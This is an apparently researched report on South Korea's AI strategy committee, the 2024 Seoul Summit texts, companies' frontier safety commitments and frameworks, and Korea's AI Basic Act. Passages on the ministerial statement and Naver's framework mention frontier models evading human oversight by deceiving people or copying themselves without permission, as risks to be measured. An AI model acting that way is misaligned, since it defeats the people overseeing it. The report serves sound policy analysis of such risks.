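# South Korea's National AI Committee and Korea's role in international AI governance

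## The committee and its part in Korea's AI diplomacy

The National AI Strategy Committee is the presidential body that steers South Korea's policy on artificial intelligence. It began in September 2024 as the National AI Committee, took its present name and form a year later under a new president, and became a statutory body in January 2026. Most of its work is domestic, covering computing capacity, data, industry and public services, and a smaller part concerns what Korean ministries do abroad.

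In May 2024, four months before the committee existed, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit. Governments and companies made commitments on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments also agreed to work together through AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. These commitments required follow-up work from several Korean ministries. From September 2024, the committee, chaired by the president, was responsible for coordinating those ministries.

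### From Yoon's committee to Lee's

President Yoon Suk Yeol announced his plan for a committee at a meeting on semiconductors in April 2024, and the committee launched on 26 September. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"* lists 30 private experts, ten ministers, the president's science chief and a deputy director of the National Security Office as members. Yoon chaired the committee, and Yeom Jae-ho, a university president, was his deputy. One of the five subcommittees, led by Oh Hye-yeon, a computer scientist at the science university KAIST, dealt with safety and trust, but none dealt with foreign relations.

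Soon after the committee was formed, Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Choi Sang-mok presided as acting president at the committee's third meeting, on 20 February 2025. Ministries brought proposals on computing, start-ups and data, according to Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held*. The only international proposals were to recruit talent from abroad and to extend a Korean research laboratory in the United States to Europe, and AI safety was not on the agenda.

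President Lee Jae Myung relaunched the committee on 8 September 2025, again with the president as chair. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities* describes eight subcommittees and a council of vice-ministerial AI officers, one from each ministry. The first standing vice chair, Lim Moon-young, met the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio within days of the launch. Bengio said he would join a global advisory group if Korea formed one.

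The committee got its legal basis from the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, during the impeachment crisis. According to the OECD's policy database entry *국가인공지능위원회*, the Act merged 19 bills and provided for both the committee and an AI safety institute. The Act took effect in January 2026.

Ha Jung-woo, the president's AI secretary, left on 29 April 2026 and Lim on 6 May, both to stand for the ruling party in June by-elections. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, filled in as vice chair. *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026), in the trade daily ETNews, reported that the AI secretary post had been vacant for 100 days by 6 August and that work on policy and overseas projects was struggling. Ha returned at the end of August as the committee's standing vice chair, and Lee Hae-min became AI secretary on 1 September.

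### What it can decide and what it can only recommend

The committee deliberates and votes on government-wide plans. At its second plenary, in February 2026, it approved the Korea AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, two weeks after a report to cabinet (Lee, *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*). At the third, on 6 November, it adopted a framework for AI legislation. 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, attributes this to the number of bills that mention AI, 477 in about 29 months. Ministries are now to consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they draft new ones. The rule applies to the government and does not stop legislators from tabling new bills.

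A steering committee meets every two weeks between plenaries. According to DigitalToday, it reviews each ministry's progress on the Korea AI Action Plan every quarter and looks for overlapping investments. DigitalToday also reports that in March 2026 the committee made public the government's whole AI budget, 9.9 trillion won across 741 projects.

The plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), contains 99 tasks and 326 items. The committee calls the items "policy recommendations". The science ministry leads 121 of them, by far the most of any ministry, and the committee leads only nine. The stopgap of mid-2026 therefore looks awkward, because from May to August the science minister also ran the body that reviews the recommendations.

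Coordination has had gaps too. 김 (2026) reports in *정부, AI 협력체계 재가동…이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 쟁점 챙길 것"* that the council of AI officers met on 2 October 2026 for the first time in about nine months. Lee Hae-min, who was chairing it for the first time, complained that divisions between ministries slow good policies, according to 박 (2026) in *이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 칸막이 없애야"…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*.

### Who acts for Korea abroad

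The science ministry usually represents Korea at AI summits. In February 2026, Bae co-chaired the ministerial council of the Global Partnership on AI in New Delhi, DigitalToday reported. The partnership is a 44-country forum that works from the OECD's AI principles. The ministry also promotes Korean companies. In October, its vice minister took 24 ambassadors around the stands of an AI fair in Seoul, according to *글로벌 AI 협력 강화 최선"...류제명, 주한대사단과 한국 AI 생태계 탐방* (홍, 2026).

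The foreign ministry handles the United Nations and most other multilateral forums. Its UN ambassador became co-chair of the UN's dialogue on AI governance in October (The Korea Herald, *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*, 2026). Korea AISI, the country's AI safety institute, does the technical work with its counterparts. The president sometimes acts himself. On 24 July 2026, he presented his vision for AI to business leaders in a speech in San Francisco (Lee, *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

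That leaves the committee with coordination and strategy. In *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* (Jie, 2026), Ha said the committee had so far concentrated on setting direction and now had to produce results. Its one large foreign project to date is with the United Arab Emirates. After Lee's state visit there in 2025, the committee ran working groups in five fields, and ministries then held a joint investment forum on AI infrastructure and semiconductors. DigitalToday lists this cooperation among the committee's main results. It is an investment partnership with no evident link to the commitments governments made in Seoul.

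### The international chapter of the Korea AI Action Plan

The third of the plan's three pillars is a contribution to a "global AI basic society". At home, an AI basic society is one where the state uses AI to guarantee people's everyday needs in work, welfare, health care and education. The international version is much less developed. Korean diplomats are to spread good examples of the idea at multilateral meetings, but the chapter does not define what another country would have to do to become such a society.

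Strategic field 12, on pages 159 to 165, holds the international tasks. In its opening the drafters cast Korea as a "global coordinator" that narrows the regulatory gaps between major countries and helps to establish interoperable standards. They admit that Korea's own effort is scattered, with standards, diplomacy, industrial strategy and data policy in separate ministries. The recommendations with dates are these:

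| Task | Recommendation | Lead | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | A single national system for AI standards | Committee | Third quarter 2026 |
| 97 | Roadmap for AI standards strategy | Industry ministry | Fourth quarter 2026 |
| 97 | Cross-ministry body on supply chains, trade, emerging security issues and development aid | Foreign ministry | Second quarter 2026 |
| 97 | Global leadership strategy for industrial AI | Foreign, science and industry ministries | Third quarter 2026 |
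| 97 | Scheme for interoperable AI data and services | Science and industry ministries | Fourth quarter 2026 |
| 98 | Plan for an Asia-Pacific AI hub and AI centre | Science ministry | Second quarter 2026 |
| 98 | Survey of public AI funds, then a plan for global joint investment | Science ministry | Second and fourth quarters 2026 |
| 98 | Two-track partnerships and an action plan for the APEC AI Initiative | Foreign ministry | Fourth quarter 2026, with reviews to the end of 2030 |
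| 98 | Strategy for Korean AI firms entering foreign markets | Industry ministry | Fourth quarter 2026 |
| 98 | AI hub embassies and a "global AI diplomacy platform" | Foreign ministry | Second quarter 2026 |
| 99 | Plan for safety technology and continuous evaluation of advanced AI | Science ministry with Korea AISI | Fourth quarter 2026 |
| 99 | National AI safety framework, interoperable with foreign regulation | Korea AISI | Fourth quarter 2026 |
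| 99 | Leading role in forming global norms on AI safety | Foreign ministry | Fourth quarter 2026 |

The committee leads one item in the table, the system for standards, and helps supervise others. It is to meet the science ministry regularly about the Asia-Pacific hub, and the joint investment is to follow the committee's strategy, with a check every six months.

The hub would be a special district for AI talent, start-ups and large technology companies from around the region. The science ministry is to work out a package of visas, office space, computing power, data and lighter regulation. The drafters tie the hub, the investment plan and the export strategy to the APEC AI Initiative, which Korea steered through the Asia-Pacific forum in 2025. They describe the initiative as a platform for joint innovation and for assessing how ready member economies are for AI.

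The foreign ministry is to pursue joint research, bases and commercial ventures, and joint entry into third countries, with the United States, the European Union and others that share Korea's values. With Southeast Asia and the wider Global South, it is to emphasize exchanges, seminars and projects on local problems such as climate and health. Selected embassies are each to get a "global chief AI officer" with authority to coordinate scattered channels of cooperation.

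Task 99 is devoted to AI safety. The drafters argue that winning the competition in safety technology amounts to winning the competition for global trust, and that this will open a new economic order for Korean companies. As groundwork, they cite Korea's attendance at the British safety summit, a statement of intent on safety science and the founding of Korea AISI. They do not mention the summit Korea hosted in Seoul, which produced the statement of intent.

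Korea AISI is to start a joint research initiative with its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, including staff exchanges. An outsider could check whether this happened. The foreign ministry is to lead the formation of global safety norms through the OECD, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI by the end of 2026. This is harder to judge because the plan names no text, meeting or decision that would count as success.

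### Progress by December 2026

The committee's global cooperation division launched a cross-ministry consultation body on global AI governance in June 2026 and had begun to set up the national system for standards by the committee's first anniversary on 8 September, according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished*.

The June body is probably the cross-ministry body that the plan assigned the foreign ministry to create by the end of that month, although the "global AI diplomacy platform" had the same deadline and a similar purpose. Credit for the launch is hard to divide because the plan gave both jobs to the foreign ministry, the committee reported the launch as its own achievement, and the science minister was in charge of the committee at the time. Money Today's account does not describe the body's membership, meetings or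 decisions, so the launch is evidence that officials from different ministries had a place to talk, but not yet that they agreed on anything. On standards, the committee said only that it had begun work, with three weeks left before its own deadline.

The hub, the survey of funds and the AI embassies were all due by the end of June, but the same newspaper summary mentions none of them. It may well have left out work in progress, though a committee presenting its first year would probably put a finished hub plan near the top. The safety items run until 31 December 2026.

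The committee now has ten divisions, including one for global cooperation, which Yoon's committee lacked. Yoon's committee also had a division with safety in its name, and the current one does not. Another division may handle safety work, but that work no longer has an obvious head like Oh Hye-yeon in 2024.

### The task force of 2 December 2026

At the November plenary the committee also voted to set up seven new task forces. On 2 December it launched a task force for strategic global AI cooperation, very likely one of the seven, headed by Ha. *국가AI전략위, 글로벌 AI 협력 TF 출범…해외시장·기술주권 확보 추진* (김, 2026) reports that fourteen committee members and officials from seven ministries attended the first meeting, and that the science and foreign ministries gave the opening presentations. The private members include Oh Hye-yeon and people from SK Telecom and EY Consulting.

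The task force is to choose partner countries by matching Korean technical strengths to foreign demand. It will draw up a "policy menu" that sets out each country's level of technology and the possible areas of cooperation in six fields:

- physical AI, such as robots
- full-stack AI, the whole chain from chips to services
- health care and pandemic response
- climate and the environment
- AI safety
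- AI in public services

Officials will then check where Korean companies could take part and pick strategic projects for each country. They also plan to set rules on how much technology Korea discloses to partners and for what purposes, to prevent leaks and export control violations. In 2027, the government wants to bring proposals on AI cooperation to the G20, the OECD, APEC and the AI summit in Geneva.

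Most of this is trade policy. Five of the six fields cover things Korean companies might sell. The selection method begins with demand and company participation, so it favours partners who buy, and foreign safety institutes buy very little. The disclosure rules protect Korean technology, but they could hinder safety work if they limited what Korea AISI may share with its counterparts about Korean models. Ha's statement at the launch was about alliances, markets and technological leadership. In September he had spoken of making Korea an "indispensable" part of the world's AI supply chain, as quoted in Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026).

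Korea's commercial diplomacy could also help it shape AI rules. All four of the 2027 venues discuss rules as well as business, and a country will get a better hearing for the rules it proposes if others depend on its chips and models. Common standards help both exporters and regulators. The argument in task 99, that safety earns trust and trust earns markets, could also give a commercially minded committee a reason to fund safety research. So far, the committee has concentrated on partners and projects and left safety to the science ministry, the foreign ministry and Korea AISI. The proposals for 2027 will be a good indication of whether that changes, but the task force has only begun to discuss them.

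## The 2024 AI Seoul Summit: its declaration and the companies' safety commitments

The safety work that the committee now leaves to ministries and Korea AISI dates back to the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments adopted three texts there, and 16 companies made safety commitments about their most advanced models. None of the texts or commitments is legally binding.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

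The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The 28 governments present signed a declaration on the risks of AI and agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio. Four major developers also agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. On 21 May, President Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired a video session of leaders and company heads, where Yoon said that Korea would set up its own safety institute. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, closed the ministers' day in Seoul on 22 May.

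The Bletchley summit had been about safety. In Seoul, Yoon added innovation and inclusion as core values for AI. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported that his office presented this wider agenda as one of the summit's two main achievements, the other being that heads of government, and no longer only ministers, had agreed on a text. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) notes that Yoon and Sunak had published a joint article on the same three themes beforehand, so Korea cannot take all the credit for the agenda. A smaller item, low-power AI chips, looks more distinctly Korean. Lee Jong-ho promoted them at the close of the summit, and the ministers encouraged their use in their joint statement.

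The wider agenda gave countries without frontier developers a reason to take part. It also took up much of the ministers' statement, which has six paragraphs on safety and seven on innovation and inclusivity.

### What governments signed

| Text | Date | Parties | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals; compatible rules; support for safety institutes |
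| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May | The same | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Description of severe risks; plan to work on thresholds |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | Safety frameworks, thresholds, promise to withhold models that are too dangerous |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May | 14 companies | Responsible development and use of AI |

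Ten countries signed the first two texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 17 signed only the ministers' statement, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Chinese officials attended in person and joined the ministers' discussions, but China is not listed as a signatory.

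The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) recognised a "particular responsibility" of frontier developers and noted the companies' commitments, but added no duties of its own. The annexed Statement of Intent is more specific but also non-binding. Its signatories listed steps they "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. They also declared an ambition to form a network of institutes, which became the International Network in November 2024.

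In the summit's most substantive text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without countermeasures.

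*New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, a UK government press release from the same day, described this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' own wording was more cautious. They planned to collaborate with companies and researchers "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France, and did not assign the work to any particular body.

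### What the companies promised

Ten of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May are North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, and Cohere from Canada. Mistral AI is the only European signatory. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu is from China, and Naver and Samsung Electronics are from Korea. On 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined.

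Each company committed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. The full text of the commitments has eight paragraphs under three outcomes and is available in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Five of the eight commitments concern risk management. Companies are to assess a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They are to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and monitor how close a model is to reaching them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue to develop or deploy it only if it judges that safeguards will keep the remaining risk below that level. If no safeguards can do so, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

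This is the strongest promise companies made in Seoul, but its force depends on the thresholds. Companies set these themselves, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate", and also judge whether a model has crossed one. A company with vague thresholds could keep this promise without ever having to stop. The definitions at the end of the text call for thresholds clear enough for someone to detect a breach, but do not specify who.

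The second outcome, accountability, requires companies to maintain internal governance for these commitments, with assigned roles and enough resources. The third is transparency. Companies must publish how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should also give governments more detailed information and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

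The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the changes and their reasons.

A day later, Lee Jong-ho announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which more Korean companies signed. Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research joined Naver, Samsung and foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. Its wording was more general. The Jakarta Post's *Leading AI firms pledge responsible tech development* (2024) quotes promises to "minimize risks" and to enable robust evaluations of safety.

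### Naver and Samsung

Naver, Korea's biggest internet portal, unveiled its AI safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit, according to Eastern Mirror's *Naver unveils AI safety framework to respond to possible risks* (2024). In an English account that August, NAVER (2024) divided the risks into loss of control, in which AI systems severely disempower humanity, and misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons.

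To address loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator of performance. To address misuse, it sorted systems by purpose and by their need for safeguards. If that need was high, Naver would release a general-purpose system only after adding safeguards and would not release a special-purpose system.

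Naver's framework set a schedule for measuring the risk of losing control but did not define what result would be too dangerous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that Naver's had no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, and was the only one without measures to protect model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model.

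On 7 July 2026, Naver published a new version of its framework, *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which focuses on services such as search and shopping agents. Many of these services now combine several models from inside and outside the company. Naver sorts the risks by who could suffer (users, the wider public or the "AI service ecosystem") and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value, or freedom from unjust discrimination). A service now gets a full impact assessment before launch if it operates in a field that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact and could seriously affect people. Other services get lighter checks, depending on how widely people will use them. Naver had opened an AI Safety Center in March 2026.

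In *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, Lee (2026) reports that Song Dae-seop, Naver's safety policy leader, presented the change as a broadening from single models to services that tens of millions of people use. This makes sense for an internet company, since most of the harm Naver could plausibly do would come through its services.

As a response to the Seoul commitments, however, Naver's new framework is weaker than the 2024 version. Its categories build on the misuse half of the earlier framework. It drops loss of control, the quarterly evaluations of frontier models, and the instruction not to deploy the riskiest systems. For the most serious box in its matrix, it calls for an assessment before launch and more evaluations afterwards. As the commitments require, Naver explained why it now concentrates on services, but it gave no reason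 for dropping loss of control. It could fairly argue that its models are not frontier AI under the definition agreed in Seoul, but the same argument applied in May 2024, when it signed.

Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung assesses the safety of every model against public benchmarks for problems such as toxicity, bias and untruthfulness. A red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, looks for security flaws, and Samsung plans a second assessment after developers have dealt with them. The framework has no section on weapons or loss of control, no threshold for severe risk and no condition under which Samsung would withhold a model.

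Samsung's *AI Ethics* web page presents the framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge and links its announcement to the Paris summit of February 2025. The page, last updated in June 2026, does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung also signed. Samsung probably fulfilled the pledge, but its five-page guide to on-device AI does not meet the commitments' requirement for a framework on severe risks.

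### How many published, and what changed afterwards

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories, including Naver, had published a framework on severe risks. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* puts Samsung and IBM in a separate group of companies that had only summarised their existing practices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies, including every Chinese signatory, as having failed to honour the commitment.

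Companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so most arrived shortly before the Paris deadline or after it. The deadline probably pushed some companies to publish, but Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no full framework in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026.

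The published frameworks are thin by the standards of older industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, just behind Naver with 10%. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework, ranked third. They deliberately set a demanding benchmark, and they scored what companies had written, not what they did. Their most useful finding is therefore a comparison within the group: a company that adopted the best of the twelve frameworks' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

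Companies have both strengthened and weakened their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its own to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber capabilities.

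The most important revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This version dropped the earlier commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone will fall behind less careful competitors, and that the prospect of a costly pause had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. In place of the commitment, it added a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risk.

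Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. They prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the added transparency.

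The promise made in Seoul has no exception for what competitors do, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with it. Under the commitments, a company that changes its approach only has to publish its reasons, which Anthropic did. On a generous reading, that provision applies to every paragraph of the commitments, so a signatory could abandon even the promise to stop if it explained why.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strict action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got a failing grade, told Axios that the institute's index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. Neither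 point casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, which in Anthropic's case is plain from the company's own policy.

### From voluntary promises to law

Nobody can penalise a company for breaking the Seoul commitments. Bengio welcomed them but said that regulation would have to follow. There was already reason for doubt, because three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had yet to give UK AISI access by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, citing Politico. The British government argued that the commitments set a precedent for global standards because companies from the United States, Europe, China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted the same text.

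Later laws give that answer some support. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In China, an industry initiative produced commitments that closely resemble the Seoul text, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is harder to establish how much of this came from Seoul, because METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023 and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. A few American companies had already begun the practice, and the summit added a common outline, a deadline and signatories on three continents.

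South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the summit. Article 32 imposes safety duties on developers of "high-performance" AI. The threshold is a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used to train a model, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of such systems may have to adopt a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life cycle and report on the results. The science ministry enforces the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

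*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called the Act's duties for frontier AI a world first when the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. That claim is doubtful, since the EU's AI Act had already created legal obligations for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

Like the Seoul commitments, the Korean duties address risk over a model's whole life, but they differ on the two most important points. The signatories in Seoul promised thresholds based on how dangerous a model would be, while the ministry based its threshold on an amount of computing, following a figure already used in the United States. The Act also has no equivalent of the signatories' promise not to deploy. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, criticises compute thresholds as blunt and argues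 for judging how systems perform instead. It is fair to call these thresholds blunt, but a ministry can check a number of operations far more easily than whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

It is unclear whether the duties apply to anyone. In January 2026, Korean officials believed that no existing model met the computing threshold, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. A model may also have to meet other criteria, because a draft of the ministry's safety notice combined the threshold with criteria based on risk, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Companies have since released newer models and seldom disclose how much computing they used, so the officials' view may be out of date for the largest American developers. If it still holds for Naver and Samsung, Article 32 requires nothing of them. Neither company's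 current framework contains a promise to hold back a dangerous model, so their only such promise is the voluntary one from May 2024.

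## Korea at later AI summits and at the United Nations

The ministers who met in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in France, but neither that summit nor the one after it adopted any. Korea attended both summits and signed their final texts. During the same period, it took on larger roles in the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and at the United Nations.

| Meeting | Who acted for Korea | Result | Severe risks from frontier AI |
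|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Foreign and defence ministries | Non-binding blueprint | Weapons proliferation only |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Science minister Yoo Sang-im | Statement by 58 countries and two regional bodies | One sentence on earlier commitments |
| Security Council debate, September 2025 | President Lee | Speeches, no agreed text | Some speakers raised them |
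| APEC summit, Gyeongju, autumn 2025 | President Lee | APEC AI Initiative | Not a subject |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon | Declaration by 90 countries and two organisations | Absent |
| UN Global Dialogue, New York, May 2027 | Ambassador Cha Ji-hoon, as co-chair | Still to come | Safety was one of four themes in 2026 |

### Military AI, September 2024

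On 9 and 10 September 2024, just before Yoon's committee started work, the Korean foreign and defence ministries hosted an international summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The governments agreed that humans should keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and that AI should not help states or terrorists to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The second point overlaps with the severe risks that ministers had described in May, but the blueprint deals with armed forces, and the governments asked nothing of AI developers in it.

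### Paris, February 2025

French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, led the Korean delegation, which included the head of the privacy regulator. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* (2025) also listed Naver's chief executive and Samsung's chief technology officer. Bae Kyung-hoon, who ran LG's AI research arm and would lead the next delegation as science minister, was also invited.

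A week before the Paris summit, the minister said Korea would propose at the summit to take over leadership of the International Network of safety institutes, according to *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says* (Yoo, 2025). The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* reports that his speech in Paris was about AI's power consumption. He warned that it could rise tenfold and offered Korea's low-power chips as a remedy, as his predecessor had done in Seoul. He also met officials from the White House, the European Union and Singapore. The article does not mention the bid to lead the network.

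The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has six priorities, including jobs, sustainability, international cooperation and wider access to AI. Its practical results were a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory of AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not take up the thresholds or mention weapons or the loss of human control. They named information integrity and AI transparency as further work on trust and safety.

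In Korea, The Asia Business Daily presented the statement as a set of concrete plans based on the Seoul summit's three values of safety, innovation and inclusion. That description is fair for the parts on inclusion, but none of the three projects the newspaper listed concerns severe risks.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* quotes him as saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. American officials reportedly also disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity (CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*). The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security.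 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government objected to (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The Asia Business Daily wrote that both governments saw the declaration as regulatory, which fits the American complaint much better than the British one.

Korea therefore signed a text that its co-host of the Seoul summit had rejected as too thin on security. The other countries behind the Seoul Declaration, namely Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and Australia, signed too. China also signed, and within days its ambassador in Seoul pointed to the joint signature as proof of Chinese openness, at a time when the Chinese model DeepSeek was under heavy criticism abroad (The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* (2025)).

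Korea's political crisis may help explain its modest showing. Yoon was suspended from office and awaiting the court's verdict. *South Korea's summit diplomacy paralyzed* (The Korea Times, 2024) had described summit diplomacy as at a standstill since December. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, was also finance minister, and his workload at home kept him from even that month's meeting of G20 finance ministers, according to *Concerns grow over absence of Korean financial leaders at global meeting* (The Korea Times, 2025).

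The crisis made it very unlikely that a Korean leader would go to Paris. But the science minister also led the delegation to New Delhi a year later, when Korea had an elected president again. The crisis may have kept Korea's leader from speaking among the heads of government as the previous host, but there is little reason to think that it changed what Korea signed.

### The Security Council and APEC, autumn 2025

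Korea held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2025 and chose AI and international peace and security as the subject of a high-level debate. President Lee chaired the debate on 24 September, becoming the first Korean president to chair a council meeting. Yoshua Bengio was among the invited speakers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. The debate gave the subject prominence, but the council adopted no text, so governments took on no new obligations.

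Five weeks later Lee hosted the APEC leaders in Gyeongju, where they adopted the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. It aims to promote innovation for economic growth, build skills so that more people benefit from AI, and encourage private investment in AI infrastructure. Members take part voluntarily. Korea had secured agreement on an AI text from both the United States and China, which France had failed to do in Paris. The initiative focuses on growth, however, and does not address severe risks.

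President Xi Jinping used the same summit to promote a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed its founding agreement. Korea's regional initiative therefore competes with a Chinese project that also offers developing countries a part in AI.

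### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit in the series, the India AI Impact Summit, ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. According to The Korea Times (2026), Bae said before leaving that Korea would build on the Seoul summit and the APEC initiative to lead in global AI governance, and that the trip extended its AI diplomacy to the Global South. In the session for chief delegates, he spoke about digital infrastructure, the spread of AI through the economy and the new AI Basic Act. In a private meeting, the Korean side and Anthropic discussed cooperation on safety, as well as the company's new agent product, DigitalToday (2026) reported.

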